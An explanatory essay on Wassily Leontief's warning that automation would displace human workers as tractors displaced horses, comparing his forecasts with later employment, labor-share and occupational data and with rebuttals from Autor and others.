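# Wassily Leontief's automation warning: its critics and its track record

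## Leontief's warning and the horse comparison

In several texts between 1979 and 1983, the economist Wassily Leontief (1906–1999) warned that computers would reduce the role of human labor in production much as tractors had ended the role of horses. He had won the 1973 Nobel prize in economics for devising input-output analysis, a method for computing what each industry must produce to meet a given demand. The method starts from the fact that one industry's output usually serves as another industry's input (*Wassily Leontief*, The Harvard Crimson, 1973).

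Leontief's warning went against a long consensus. Since the Luddites of Nottingham wrecked knitting machines in the 1810s, economists had mostly held that workers who lose a job to a machine will find another. Porter (2016), in *Jobs threatened by machines*, a New York Times column, reported that most economists still rejected the comparison with horses, though he thought the consensus was starting to weaken.

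A few terms recur in the dispute. Technological unemployment is lasting joblessness caused by machines replacing workers faster than other work appears for them. The labor share is the fraction of national income that people earn from work rather than from owning capital. A machine is a substitute for labor when it does the worker's task, and a complement when it makes the worker's remaining tasks more valuable. One machine can be both, as the locomotive was for horses. *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay by Tim H on the forum LessWrong, recounts that twenty-nine daily coaches ran between Liverpool and Manchester in early 1830 and only one in 1833, after the railway had replaced the coach horses. But passengers and goods still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

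### The texts and their dates

Writers disagree about when Leontief first compared workers with horses. Tim H gives 1966 but cites no text from that year. Porter's "35 years ago" implies about 1981, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, give 1983. The earliest text that can be confirmed is from 1979. Leontief testified before Congress's Joint Economic Committee (1979) on May 9, and that autumn the magazine *Challenge* printed an article based on the testimony. In the article, *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) used horses and tractors to make a point about statistics.

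Labor productivity is usually measured by dividing output by the number of workers or the hours they work. Leontief wrote that a million long-distance telephone calls took several thousand switchboard operators around 1950, but only a few dozen by 1979. Productivity per operator had soared, and it would become infinite when the last operator left. Similarly, if a farm's harvest stays constant while the number of horses falls, the "productivity" of horses rises steadily while tractors are making them useless. Rising output per worker therefore does not prove that employers need workers more. This point is sound, but it is narrower than the analogy people now remember. Later in the same article, Leontief stressed that "human beings are not horses", since they can reason and vote.

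Scientific American devoted its September 1982 issue to the mechanization of work, and Leontief contributed an essay, *The Distribution of Work and Income*, which the economist Timothy Taylor quotes at length on his blog, Conversable Economist. Leontief wrote that machines that had displaced human muscle were giving way to machines that take over the functions of the nervous system, in services as well as in the production of goods. He saw reasons to believe that labor would not remain the principal factor of production. US unemployment was above 10 percent from the month the essay appeared until the following June.

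Leontief's best-known sentence comparing people to horses dates from 1983. The Cato Institute notes that he gave the keynote speech at a National Academy of Engineering symposium. The text became a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983). In the chapter, which the blog Fabius Maximus reprints, he wrote that the role of humans as the leading factor of production "is bound to diminish", just as tractors had reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming. The comparison is central to this passage, and this is the version that later writers have attacked or defended.

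### The steps of the argument

Leontief accepted that two centuries of machinery had been good for workers. Engines replaced physical labor but complemented mental labor, because somebody had to control them, and that work demanded more mental skill as the engines grew more intricate. Employers competed for that mental labor, so real wages rose, and by Leontief's account the labor share rose too. He concluded in *Technological Advance, Economic Growth, and the Distribution of Income*, also from 1983, that the market had spread incomes well because of the kind of technology the nineteenth century happened to have.

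On this view, computers differ because they do the mental part of the work. The competition that had once raised wages and the labor share was now likely to lower both. Leontief argued that a machine can in principle replace any worker who does the job by following specific instructions. Less skilled workers would often, though not always, be replaced first, and office computers would move from simple mental tasks to harder ones. He made one exception, for creative imagination, "the only faculty that seems to be irreplaceable by machines". But he thought only a relatively few outstanding people have an imagination that others value widely, so creative work could hardly employ everyone else.

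"In principle" leaves out cost, which Leontief dealt with separately. An employer compares the total cost of all inputs under each available technology and chooses the cheapest combination. Workers keep their jobs as long as the machine costs more, so a wage cut can delay their replacement. Leontief thought the delay would be temporary, because machines would keep improving and wages can fall only so far.

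Leontief agreed with the obvious objection that workers leave factories for offices, shops and hospitals. He called such movements "lateral shifts" and explained that as people grow richer they spend a larger part of their income on services, and that businesses buy in services they once provided for themselves. Employment figures therefore combine the growth of services with the opposing effect of electronics displacing labor. But he argued that the shift toward services has to slow down at some point, after they make up 60, 70 or even 90 percent of output, and that displacement would then prevail. This part of the argument is hard to test, because he expected strong employment in services for the time being and didn't say when it would end. He also conceded in the 1983 chapter that nobody could interpret the employment figures properly without a far more detailed study of displacement.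 He and the economist Faye Duchin published one in 1986.

Leontief thought the problem was urgent because the working week had stopped getting shorter. In manufacturing it fell from 67 hours in 1870 to about 42 in the mid-1940s, while young people also stayed in school longer. Machines were saving labor throughout this period, and families took part of the gain as leisure because their pay was rising. Leontief called this "voluntary" technological unemployment, a confusing label, since these people had jobs and worked fewer hours at them. In 1977 the normal week, adjusted for longer vacations and more holidays, was still 41.8 hours.

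Machines kept saving labor after the war. Leontief reasoned that if the labor saved no longer went into shorter work weeks, technological unemployment would enter "a virulent involuntary phase". By 1982 he thought he could see this in the figures, which showed "a chronic increase in unemployment" from one business cycle to the next.

A fixed work week leads to lost jobs only if demand for goods and services grows too slowly to take up the hours that machines save. Leontief's case for that was thin. He accepted that investment creates jobs, but argued that each new job needed more capital than the last. A job took perhaps $10,000 around 1960 and $20,000 in 1979, and would easily take $50,000 twenty years later, even without much inflation. Faster investment would also bring in labor-saving machines faster. His example was a new copper smelter that had cost $450 million and ran with fewer than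 fifty men per shift. The smelter is a striking case, but it is one plant, in an industry that suits machines. The cost of creating a job also does not determine how many jobs a richer economy, with more capital to invest, will create. Conversable Economist fairly complains, too, that the 1982 essay has very little on the new industries that technology creates.

### What happened to the horses

The US horse population grew for decades before it collapsed. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, the number of horses and mules grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, even as the telegraph replaced the Pony Express and railroads replaced the stagecoach. Growing cities needed horses for cabs and omnibuses. The increase continued after 1900. Steckel and White (2012), in *Engines of Growth*, place the peak of animal-powered farming between 1910 and 1920, when American farmers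 used more than 21 million horses and another 5 million mules. By 1960 the country had about 3 million horses and mules.

The tractor was at first a poor substitute for the horse. Manufacturers began selling gasoline models in 1902, but these weighed 20,000 to 30,000 pounds, and farmers could use them only for threshing and for plowing hard, dry ground. In 1910 there were about 1,000 in the whole country. By 1917, when Ford brought out the Fordson, the average tractor weighed 2,000 to 6,000 pounds and cost less than $1,000. International Harvester's Farmall of 1925 could cultivate a growing crop as well as plow, and rubber tires, which arrived in 1932, let tractors move faster and do less damage to the fields. But Tim H notes that in 1940 a majority of farms still had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5 percent had a tractor and no animals. By 1954 farmers owned 4.3 million tractors,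 and their horses and mules, worth $2.6 billion in 1910, were worth little more than $230 million.

Nearly sixty years passed between the first commercial tractors and around 1960, when, according to Steckel and White, their spread was essentially complete. Someone who judged the tractor by its first two decades would have thought the horse quite safe. For the same reason, a few decades in which computers do little harm to employment are weaker evidence against Leontief than they look. They are not evidence for him either, since many machines, such as the locomotive, never become general substitutes.

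The tractor also displaced people, which makes it an awkward example for Leontief. Steckel and White estimate that mechanization moved more than eight million workers off farms and into other employment, and that manufacturing and services absorbed them long ago. Leontief wrote in 1983 that it was as wrong to say that displaced workers will necessarily find other jobs as to say it of displaced horses. This is true, because no law of economics guarantees a new job, but the farm workers did find other work, unlike the horses.

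### Remedies

Leontief did not want to slow automation. Some advocates of full employment wanted industry to favor labor-intensive methods, but he called this "Luddite medicine" and expected it to do more harm than the problem it was meant to cure. He also rejected general wage cuts, the remedy of free-market libertarians, because they would stop the trend only temporarily. He held to his own two-part proposal from 1979 to 1983.

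The first was to share out the work, rather than have some people fully employed and the rest idle. The country should resume the old decline in working time through shorter days and weeks, longer vacations, earlier retirement and longer schooling. But workers with fewer hours take home less pay. Raising hourly wages to make up the difference would backfire, he argued in the 1983 chapter, because more expensive labor gives employers a reason to bring in machines sooner. He thought wages should keep reflecting what labor is worth to an employer who could buy a machine instead.

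The second part was therefore income from outside the labor market. Government would supplement earnings with transfers, as Leontief pointed out it already did through Social Security, unemployment insurance and Medicare. He also cited the European practice of paying benefits to people on short hours. In the 1982 essay he explained the need for such income with a story about Adam and Eve. Technology is slowly taking humanity back into Paradise, he argued, but if all goods came without work, nobody would earn a wage, and without new income policies "everyone would starve in Paradise". This problem arises only when a market pays people solely for their labor. Leontief observed that a family on a prosperous Iowa farm avoided it because they owned their machines.

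### Four claims

The warning contains at least four predictions, though critics and defenders often treat it as one. Some of the predictions could be right while others are wrong.

1. Unemployment will keep rising. Leontief set no date for this, but he described it as a trend already under way, so the yearly unemployment rate is a fair test of it.
2. Labor will lose its place as the main factor of production. This too had no date. Leontief placed it in the long run, after the growth of services slows, and the labor share is the most natural measure of it.
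3. Particular occupations will shrink by given dates. These forecasts come from the 1986 study with Duchin, and of the four claims only this one carried dates.
4. Markets alone will not share the gains. This claim, again undated, is about who receives the income that machines produce, and it could hold even if nearly everyone who wants a job has one.

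## His forecasts compared with what happened to jobs and pay

### Unemployment and employment

Leontief was right in 1982 that unemployment had been rising from one business cycle to the next. The table gives the lowest annual unemployment rate before each slump and the highest during or after it, using figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS).

| Low before the slump | High that followed |
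|---|---|
| 3.5% (1969) | 5.9% (1971) |
| 4.9% (1973) | 8.5% (1975) |
| 5.8% (1979) | 9.7% (1982) |
| 5.3% (1989) | 7.5% (1992) |
| 4.0% (2000) | 6.0% (2003) |
| 4.6% (2007) | 9.6% (2010) |
| 3.7% (2019) | 8.1% (2020) |

Both columns rise for three rows and then stop rising. The 2010 high, after a financial crisis, nearly matched the 1982 high, but every low since 1979 has been below that year's 5.8 percent. The trend was also short when Leontief pointed to it. Unemployment averaged 6.7 percent in 1961 and fell to 3.5 percent by 1969, so he had already lived through one large reversal. According to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), the unemployment rate fell to 4 percent that month, even though employers cut jobs and forecasters had expected them to add 90,000.

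The unemployment rate can understate joblessness because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work. But employment also grew, from 99.5 million people in 1982 to 163.5 million in 2025. That is a 64 percent rise, compared with 59 percent for the population aged 16 and over. The share of that population with a job rose from 57.8 percent in 1982 to 64.4 percent in 2000, then fell to 59.7 percent in 2025.

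The decline since 2000 fits Leontief's forecasts better than anything else in the employment figures. But much of it occurred because the measure includes retired people, and the large generation born after the Second World War has been retiring. Among people aged 25 to 54, 83.7 percent were working or looking for work in September 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor Force Participation Rate* (2026). The other 16 percent include parents at home, students and people too ill to work, which limits how many of them automation could have displaced.

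### Hours, pay and the labor share

The working week has not resumed the decline that Leontief thought had kept unemployment down. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, notes that average weekly hours in the private sector have barely moved from around 34, and Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) gives 34.4 for November 2026. (That average includes part-timers, so it is not comparable with the 41.8 hours Leontief cited for 1977.) Machines also kept saving labor, so by his reasoning unemployment should have climbed, but it did not. The weak step in his reasoning, and the one he argued least carefully, was that demand would grow too slowly to take up the hours that machines saved.

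He did better on the labor share, although the fall came late. Indeed Hiring Lab puts labor's share of nonfarm business output at 65 percent in the early 1950s. Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* (2026) quotes Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates of 63.9 percent for the first quarter of 2000 and 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share fell about one point in the half century that brought mainframes and personal computers, then eleven points in the next 26 years. At the early 2000 share, workers would now receive about 21 percent more from the same output. The labor share index in the BLS's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell another 0.7 percent in the third quarter.

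It is much harder to say how much of this decline computers caused. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) connects the latest fall with workers' weaker bargaining position since the pandemic, when employers briefly competed hard for staff. Imports and the market power of large firms may also have contributed, and nobody can separate these causes from the total alone. Labor still receives more than half of output, so it hasn't yet lost its place as the main factor of production.

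A fall in labor's share of income doesn't mean that pay falls, because pay can rise every year and still grow more slowly than output. Recently, however, real hourly compensation, which adjusts pay and benefits for consumer prices, fell by 0.1 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026).

In a 2016 post on Conversable Economist, Timothy Taylor judged that Leontief had been wrong to expect steadily rising unemployment and had overstated his case in calling it "a simple fact" that fewer people would be needed. But Taylor also thought that incomes had grown more unequal and opportunities for low-skilled workers had shrunk, much as Leontief feared. He gives no figures for inequality, and he blames technology more confidently than a National Academies panel did in *Technology and Employment* (1987). The panel found little evidence that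 technology, rather than slow economic growth, was holding down earnings or making them more unequal. It also correctly predicted that new technology would not bring mass unemployment.

### The study with Faye Duchin

Leontief and Duchin published their forecasts for specific years in a 1984 report, *The Impacts of Automation on Employment, 1963–2000*, and in a 1986 book.

An input-output model starts from a table, *A*, that lists how much of every other industry's product each industry uses to make one unit of output, such as the steel, electricity and insurance needed per car. A second list, *d*, gives final demand, which is the goods and services that people buy for consumption, investment, government use and export. Output has to cover both what industries use up and final demand, so the list of industry outputs, *x*, satisfies *x* = *Ax* + *d*. Solving for output gives *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*d*,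 where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. Another table lists how many workers in each occupation an industry employs per unit of output. Multiplying those numbers by *x* gives employment by occupation.

The method's great advantage is that it follows a change through the whole economy. When an insurer buys word processors, the model subtracts typists at the insurer and adds workers at the electronics factory and its suppliers. Leontief and Duchin's version had 89 industries and, according to *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment* (Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori, 1987), 53 occupations. To make a forecast, Leontief and Duchin changed the model's entries to allow for robots, computers, computer-controlled machine tools, office electronics and electronic teaching devices.

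They calculated most investment within the model, from the growth of each industry's output. The rest of final demand came from outside, and for this they used a BLS forecast. They then ran four scenarios, which Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, describe in detail:

- S1 assumed no new automation, or any other technical change, after 1980.
- S2 added computer-based technology after 1980.
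- S3 added the same technology, but with faster adoption.
- S4 kept the mix of demand from S3 and scaled the total down until the number of jobs matched the likely supply of workers.

The scaling was necessary because S1, S2 and S3 all required more workers than the country would have. Leontief and Duchin assumed full employment in S4, so that scenario could not have produced a forecast of mass joblessness, whatever happened to clerks or machinists. They concluded that automation need not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000.

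Leontief and Faye Duchin's main result was that computers would reduce the labor needed in 2000 by 8 to 12 percent, compared with producing the same output with unchanged technology. Spread over the twenty years from 1980, that reduction amounts to growth in output per worker of only 0.4 to 0.6 percent a year, which is slow by historical standards. Economies had previously had much faster productivity growth without running out of work.

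### The projections for 1995

Hunt and Hunt, economists at the Upjohn Institute, an employment research organization in Michigan, obtained the S4 figures from Duchin and published those for 1982 to 1995. The table compares them with changes in official counts of jobs by occupation from 1984 to 1995, when the definitions stayed fairly stable.

| Occupation | Projected, 1982 to 1995 (millions) | Projected change | Actual change, 1984 to 1995 |
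|---|---|---|---|
| All jobs | 107.3 to 143.8 | +34% | +22% |
| All clerical workers | 18.0 to 17.8 | −1% | +21% |
| Secretaries | 4.95 to 4.59 | −7% | +1% |
| Office machine operators | 0.81 to 0.22 | −72% | +20% |
| Cashiers | 1.57 to 2.19 | +39% | +53% |
| Farmers and farm workers | 3.27 to 4.76 | +46% | −17% |

The comparison is rough because the official counts start two years later and sort some jobs differently. The projection for secretaries seems to include typists, since there were only a little over 4 million secretaries in 1980, so the actual change here combines secretaries, typists and stenographers. For office machine operators, the figure combines the three nearest official groups: computer operators, data entry keyers, and operators of duplicating, mail and other office machines. No plausible regrouping would make the clerical forecast accurate. Leontief and Duchin expected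 clerical workers to fall from 16.8 to 12.4 percent of all jobs, but in the official counts they went from 18.4 to 18.2 percent.

Leontief was the most famous pessimist about automation, but the forecast he put his name to overestimated total employment. It projected 143.8 million jobs in 1995, a level that employment did not pass until 2006. BLS counted 124.9 million people at work in 1995, almost 19 million fewer than projected, and even the whole labor force, including the unemployed, was only 132.3 million. Part of this gap comes from different definitions of employment, because the model's total for 1982 was already nearly 8 million above the official one. Comparing growth rates avoids that problem, and the forecast was still too high. It projected 34 percent growth from 1982 to 1995, while actual growth was 25 percent.

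Comparisons with later years need more care. Farm employment in the official series drops by a quarter between 1999 and 2000, probably because the classification changed rather than because workers left farming.

### How the typing forecast went wrong

The forecasts depended heavily on a few assumptions, as the one for typists shows. Leontief and Duchin assumed that word processors would save 80 percent of the labor in typing, so that one typist could do the work of five, and that 70 percent of typists would have one by 1990. Since typists type all day, the labor needed per unit of output falls by 0.8 × 0.7 = 56 percent.

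The forecast assumed that 24 percent of secretaries typed full time and the rest spent a fifth of their time typing, which makes typing 0.24 + (0.76 × 0.2), or about 39 percent, of all secretarial work. Cutting the labor for typing by 56 percent therefore reduces the total secretarial labor needed by about 22 percent. Further assumptions about networked office machines lowered that total again.

The 80 percent figure came from an article in a trade magazine, *Administrative Management*. Hunt and Hunt object that Leontief and Duchin cited other studies with much smaller savings, of up to 50 percent in one and 20 percent in another, and never explained why they preferred the largest. With a saving of 50 percent, the cut would fall to 35 percent for typists and about 14 percent for secretaries. With a saving of 20 percent, the cuts would fall to 14 and 5 percent.

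Another weakness was that the study applied the same adoption rate to every industry and to firms of every size. Banks and insurers already had much of the equipment, so they could not get the same gains again by introducing it. In an office with one secretary, a word processor might save four fifths of the secretary's time, but the firm would probably keep the secretary and assign other tasks.

Hunt and Hunt's more serious criticisms concern what the model left out. Leontief and Duchin assumed that any extra work from word processors would be temporary and that good management could eliminate it. But people redraft more when redrafting is easy, and they also send more form letters and update reports more often. The same thing had happened with earlier computers. In a 1982 BLS article, *Impact of new electronic technology*, Riche recalls frequent predictions that office computers would displace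 large numbers of clerks. Instead, clerical employment rose from about 10 million in 1960 to more than 18 million in 1980. The ordinary volume of paperwork grew faster than computers eliminated jobs, and managers began to order analyses that had previously cost too much.

The model's treatment of demand for final goods and services had the same problem. If office automation is as dramatic as Leontief and Duchin assumed, it should make insurance, banking and other services cheaper, and customers should buy more of them. Hunt and Hunt thought it inappropriate to assume a revolution in production without any change in what people buy. Cheaper services would not necessarily have saved every clerical job, but the model could not test whether they would.

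The last omission explains the strange forecast for farms. Computers were the only source of productivity growth in the model, and they seemed to have little use in farm work. As demand for food grew, farm output could therefore keep up only if the number of farm workers rose. Hunt and Hunt called this result an artifact of the model and asked for a baseline in which productivity kept rising at its usual rate in each industry. Leaving out that growth made the study underestimate how much labor technology would save, while assuming fixed demand made it overestimate the damage to clerical work, so a reliable forecast would have required correcting both errors.

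Hunt and Hunt did praise Leontief and Duchin for stating their assumptions openly, and they considered the model a significant advance. Their own expectation, that clerical jobs would not grow much more slowly than other jobs over the next decade, was close to what happened.

Leontief and Duchin deserve some credit on typing itself. Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri (1997), in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*, found that employers had cut their use of typists faster than BLS expected. The bureau had forecast slightly more typists and word-processor operators in 1995 than in 1984. Their number fell by 28 percent, from 922,000 to 662,000, while the number of secretaries rose by 12 percent. Most office workers now type their own letters, and few firms keep a typing pool.

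For typists, the clerical forecast can reasonably be defended as merely early, since the job declined as the technology spread, but more slowly than an 80 percent saving would suggest. That defense is weaker for clerical workers as a whole, whose numbers grew by 4 million in the period when they were forecast to fall. A student who avoided office work in 1984 because of the forecast would have been badly advised for at least the next decade.

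## Economic reasons why automation has not ended the need for workers

Total employment grew for four decades after Leontief's warning, but this is reassuring only if the causes of that growth still apply. Economists offer three main explanations: the amount of work is not fixed, machines raise the value of the tasks they cannot do, and even a producer who is worse than others at everything has something useful to offer. Each explanation depends on a condition that can fail, as happened with horses when engines replaced them.

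### The lump-of-labor charge

When a machine takes over a job, it usually lowers the cost of the product. Competition then lowers the price, customers either buy more of the product or spend the savings on something else, and somebody has to produce whatever they buy. Critics therefore often accuse people who fear automation of the lump-of-labor fallacy, the mistake of assuming that the amount of work is fixed, so that every job a machine takes over is lost for good. According to Brynjolfsson and McAfee, this criticism became so widely accepted that its supporters dismissed the idea that technology could reduce employment as a fallacy.

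Leontief mostly avoided the mistake of assuming that the number of jobs is fixed. He allowed for growing employment in services, and in the 1979 article he granted that there would be no technological unemployment "if workers agreed to accept lower and lower wages". If the number of jobs were fixed, lower wages would not create new ones. He claimed that there might be too few jobs at wages people would accept.

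Leontief came closest to the lump-of-labor fallacy, the assumption that the amount of work is fixed, when he argued that automation would eliminate more jobs than the economy created once services stopped increasing their share of output. The quantity of services can keep growing after their share levels off, and so can the work of providing them. He also wrote little about goods that did not yet exist, and his model with Duchin took final demand as given.

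Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) point out in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* that economists writing during the industrial revolution also essentially failed to foresee the new industries that inventions would create. The children of displaced handloom weavers could work in the mills, but they could also become engineers or telegraph operators. But factories wiped out the weavers' own trade quite rapidly after 1815, and by many estimates wages took longer than an average working lifetime to reflect the gains in productivity.

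Brynjolfsson and McAfee accept that human wants may be unlimited, but deny that this guarantees anyone a job. Demand for transport has grown enormously over the past century, but that did not keep horses in work. They joke that someone in the early 1900s, seeing that horses had stayed in demand until then, could have dismissed worries about their future as a "lump of equine labor fallacy." The objection to Leontief therefore holds only if people remain the best way to meet at least some of the new demand.

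Demand for horses also held up for a very long time as technology let each horse do more work. From about 1750 England built canals, on which one horse could pull roughly fifty times the weight it could pull in a cart, and some observers predicted that transport would need far fewer horses. But Tim H recounts that cheaper transport brought much more freight, and total demand for horses grew or at least held steady. A canal route needed roughly fifty times its earlier traffic to employ as many horses as it had with carts, and it is hard to say whether any route reached that level.

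In 1831, one coach owner predicted that railways would bring "annihilation". He was right about coaches that competed directly with trains, but new work for horses around the stations more than made up for the loss. The internal combustion engine was different because it could handle the short trips from the station and the plowing as well as long journeys. Even so, a 1915 tractor sales booklet still assured farmers that they would always need some horses for light jobs.

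The best remaining argument that workers will still be needed is that people want some things only from other people. Brynjolfsson and McAfee give the examples of live theater, sport, teaching, therapy and the hospitality of a familiar bar. Horses also kept a few jobs of this kind, in racing and pony rides. People surely want more from each other than they ever wanted from horses, but nobody has shown that this demand could employ everyone, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee concede that it might not.

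### Autor on the tasks that machines leave to people

In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), the MIT economist David Autor offered the most influential modern explanation of why work has lasted. The essay never mentions Leontief, but it bears directly on his argument.

Autor notes that most jobs combine many tasks, so a machine can replace the worker in some and complement the worker in the rest. He uses the economist Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model to illustrate how the remaining tasks gain value. In the model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a product is worthless if any step in making it fails.

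Suppose making a product takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds 90 percent of the time. The first nine all succeed only about 39 percent of the time, so perfecting the tenth raises the share of good products by about 4 percentage points. If machines make the first nine steps perfect, perfecting the tenth raises that share by 10 points. The worker who does the tenth step becomes more than twice as valuable without getting any better at it, as long as machines don't take over that step too.

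Workers do not always benefit. A builder who can use a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will probably earn less as excavators spread. Pay also rises little if many other people can do the remaining tasks. Autor cites a study of US real estate brokers in which, when house prices rose, so many people became brokers that the average broker gained nothing.

#### When higher productivity creates jobs

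Whether an industry gains or loses workers depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose workers become twice as productive and the price of their product halves. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, customers buy 2ᵉ times as much. Each unit takes half the labor, so employment is 2ᵉ⁻¹ times its old level.

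- At an elasticity of 1.5, employment rises by about 41 percent.
- At 1, it stays the same.
- At 0.5, it falls by about 29 percent.

The example assumes that labor is the only cost. If wages make up half the cost and other costs stay the same, doubling productivity cuts the price by only a quarter. Even with a demand elasticity of 1.5, the industry's employment then falls by about 23 percent, though its suppliers sell more and may hire. Elastic demand therefore protects jobs less in industries that spend heavily on materials and equipment.

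A World Economic Forum (2016) article cites the economist James Bessen's finding that nineteenth-century machines took over more than 98 percent of the labor in weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs grew. For that to happen, cloth output must have risen more than fiftyfold, helped by falling prices and by growing populations and incomes. In contrast, farming's share of American workers fell from 41 percent in 1900 to 2 percent in 2000, because people do not eat twice as much when food costs half as much.

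People who spend less on food have more to spend on other things. Autor notes that cars displaced horses but brought business to roadside motels and fast-food restaurants. Richer households also buy more restaurant meals, haircuts and fitness classes, which new technology has hardly changed. He estimates that an American in 2015 could have earned the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. Most people prefer to work longer and consume more, which counts against Leontief's assumption that demand would grow too slowly.

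Autor and the economist Anna Salomons tested this account with data from 19 countries over more than 35 years. *Robocalypse Now* (Autor and Salomons, 2017) opens with Leontief's 1983 sentence about horses and tractors. Employment fell in industries where productivity rose, but total employment generally grew, because the gains raised incomes and spending elsewhere in the economy. Over three decades, the net effect of productivity growth on employment was only a few percentage points, and population growth explained most of the rise in jobs. The data cannot firmly establish cause and effect, but they fit Leontief's picture of displacement within industries much better than his conclusion about the whole economy.

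#### Tasks without rules

Leontief and Autor largely agree about which work computers can take over. Leontief wrote that they could replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and Autor writes that they can do "routine" tasks, which people can describe completely enough to program. They disagree about how much work this leaves for people. Leontief exempted only creative imagination, which he thought would support few people. Autor also exempts all the tasks that people do without being able to state the rules, such as cracking an egg into a bowl or recognizing a bird from a glimpse. He calls this limit Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "We know more than we can tell".

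The paradox explains why jobs grew at both ends of the pay scale. Managers and professionals rely on judgment and persuasion, while cleaners, cooks and home health aides rely on dexterity and adapting to new situations. Office, sales and factory jobs, which fall in the middle of the pay scale, shrank from 60 percent of US employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. Leontief's rule identified the declining jobs fairly well, but he underestimated how many other jobs there were, some of which paid poorly. Wages in manual service occupations fell after 2000 even as their employment grew faster, and Autor suspects that workers displaced from mid-wage jobs were competing for this work.

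Autor's explanation holds only while computers struggle with tasks that people can't reduce to explicit rules, and he saw that machine learning might remove that barrier. Nobody can write a rule that covers every chair and excludes every small table, but a program can work out a statistical rule from many labeled pictures. In 2015 he judged the results "uncannily accurate at times; typically only so-so", and expected the obstacles to remain immense. AI systems can now do several of the tasks he gave as examples, including writing a persuasive paragraph, which he had listed as resisting explicit rules. He also compared Google's self-driving car to a train on invisible tracks, because a person had to take over when the road differed from the map, but its successors now carry passengers without a driver.

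By 2017 Autor was giving more attention to the pessimistic case. He and Salomons discussed economic models in which machines eventually impoverish workers, and warned that their findings could not rule this out because they came entirely from the past. They wrote that no economic law ensures that labor will stay scarce enough to pay for a reasonable standard of living. They still thought the main problem so far was increasingly unequal incomes rather than a shortage of jobs.

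### Bank tellers and cash machines

Bank tellers are Autor's best-known example, and Leontief and Duchin made a forecast for them. Hunt and Hunt give their figures as 494,000 tellers in 1982 and 404,000 in 1995, a fall of 18 percent. Official counts went up instead:

| Year | Bank tellers |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 497,000 |
| 1995 | 545,000 |
| 2006 | 608,000 |
| 2016 | 502,700 |
| 2025 | 339,200 |
| 2035 (projected) | 294,500 |

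The 2016 figure comes from the careers site CareerPlanner, and the last two come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau's own forecast for 1995 was closer, though too high. The bureau expected 693,000 tellers, including those who open new accounts, and the official count on roughly that basis was 656,000.

The banks' trade association counted 443,000 tellers at the end of 1995, 12 percent fewer than a decade earlier, according to American Banker's *Tellers Are Moving Out of Their Cage*. This differs from the official counts, which include credit unions and savings institutions that the association may have left out. The Cleveland Fed's *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (1997) describes a considerable fall in banking employment over the previous decade, while the industry grew strongly. By the association's count, Leontief and Duchin were right that teller numbers would fall but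 overstated the drop.

Autor, drawing on Bessen, explains why cash machines did not eliminate tellers. The number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. Each branch needed fewer tellers and so cost less to run, and banks opened more branches. Between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third, while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

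With two thirds as many tellers per branch and 1.4 times as many branches, banks would have employed 93 percent of the original number of tellers. New branches therefore explain why teller jobs did not collapse, but not why they increased. Autor also acknowledges that deregulation encouraged banks to open branches, so cash machines were not the only reason for the new branches.

Fortune (2026) presented the story as a lesson for the age of AI, noting that teller employment stayed broadly stable from 1980 through 2010. But between 2006 and 2025 the number of tellers fell by 44 percent, to well below the level that Leontief and Duchin had forecast for 1995. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes the decline to online banking and branch closures. Cash machines took over one of the teller's tasks and made branches cheaper to run, whereas depositing checks by phone removes much of the need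 to visit a branch.

Pay has also fallen in the selling jobs that were supposed to replace cash handling. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*, these jobs paid nearly $70,000 a year when they appeared in the early 2010s and now pay around $52,000. Autor's point about labor supply may explain the drop, since many people can learn to sell credit cards.

Leontief and Duchin were still wrong about the period they forecast, at least by the official count. Someone who became a teller in 1982 could have had a full career before the steepest losses. But the case doesn't show that partial automation generally protects jobs, because a different technology from the one everyone had been watching eventually reduced teller numbers.

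### Comparative advantage and the cost of upkeep

The last argument, based on comparative advantage, applies even if machines are better than people at everything. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task when it gives up less of other output to do that task than another producer would. Machines cannot have a comparative advantage in every task, because machine time spent on one task is unavailable for another. Mokyr and colleagues call the idea that they could "nonsensical", and conclude that most workers will still have useful tasks even if robots become far more capable.

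The logic of comparative advantage is correct, and it applies equally to horses. Tim H imagines a horse that can plow 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), and a tractor that can plow 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both, but each acre plowed means 10 fewer ton-miles of hauling for the tractor and only 5 fewer for the horse, so the horse has a comparative advantage in plowing.

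Suppose a farmer has one tractor, one horse and 3 acres to plow, and can sell any spare hauling. If the tractor plows everything, it has two fifths of the day left and hauls 20 ton-miles. If the horse plows one acre and the tractor plows the other two, the tractor has three fifths of the day left and hauls 30. The horse has added 10 ton-miles, twice what it could have hauled by itself.

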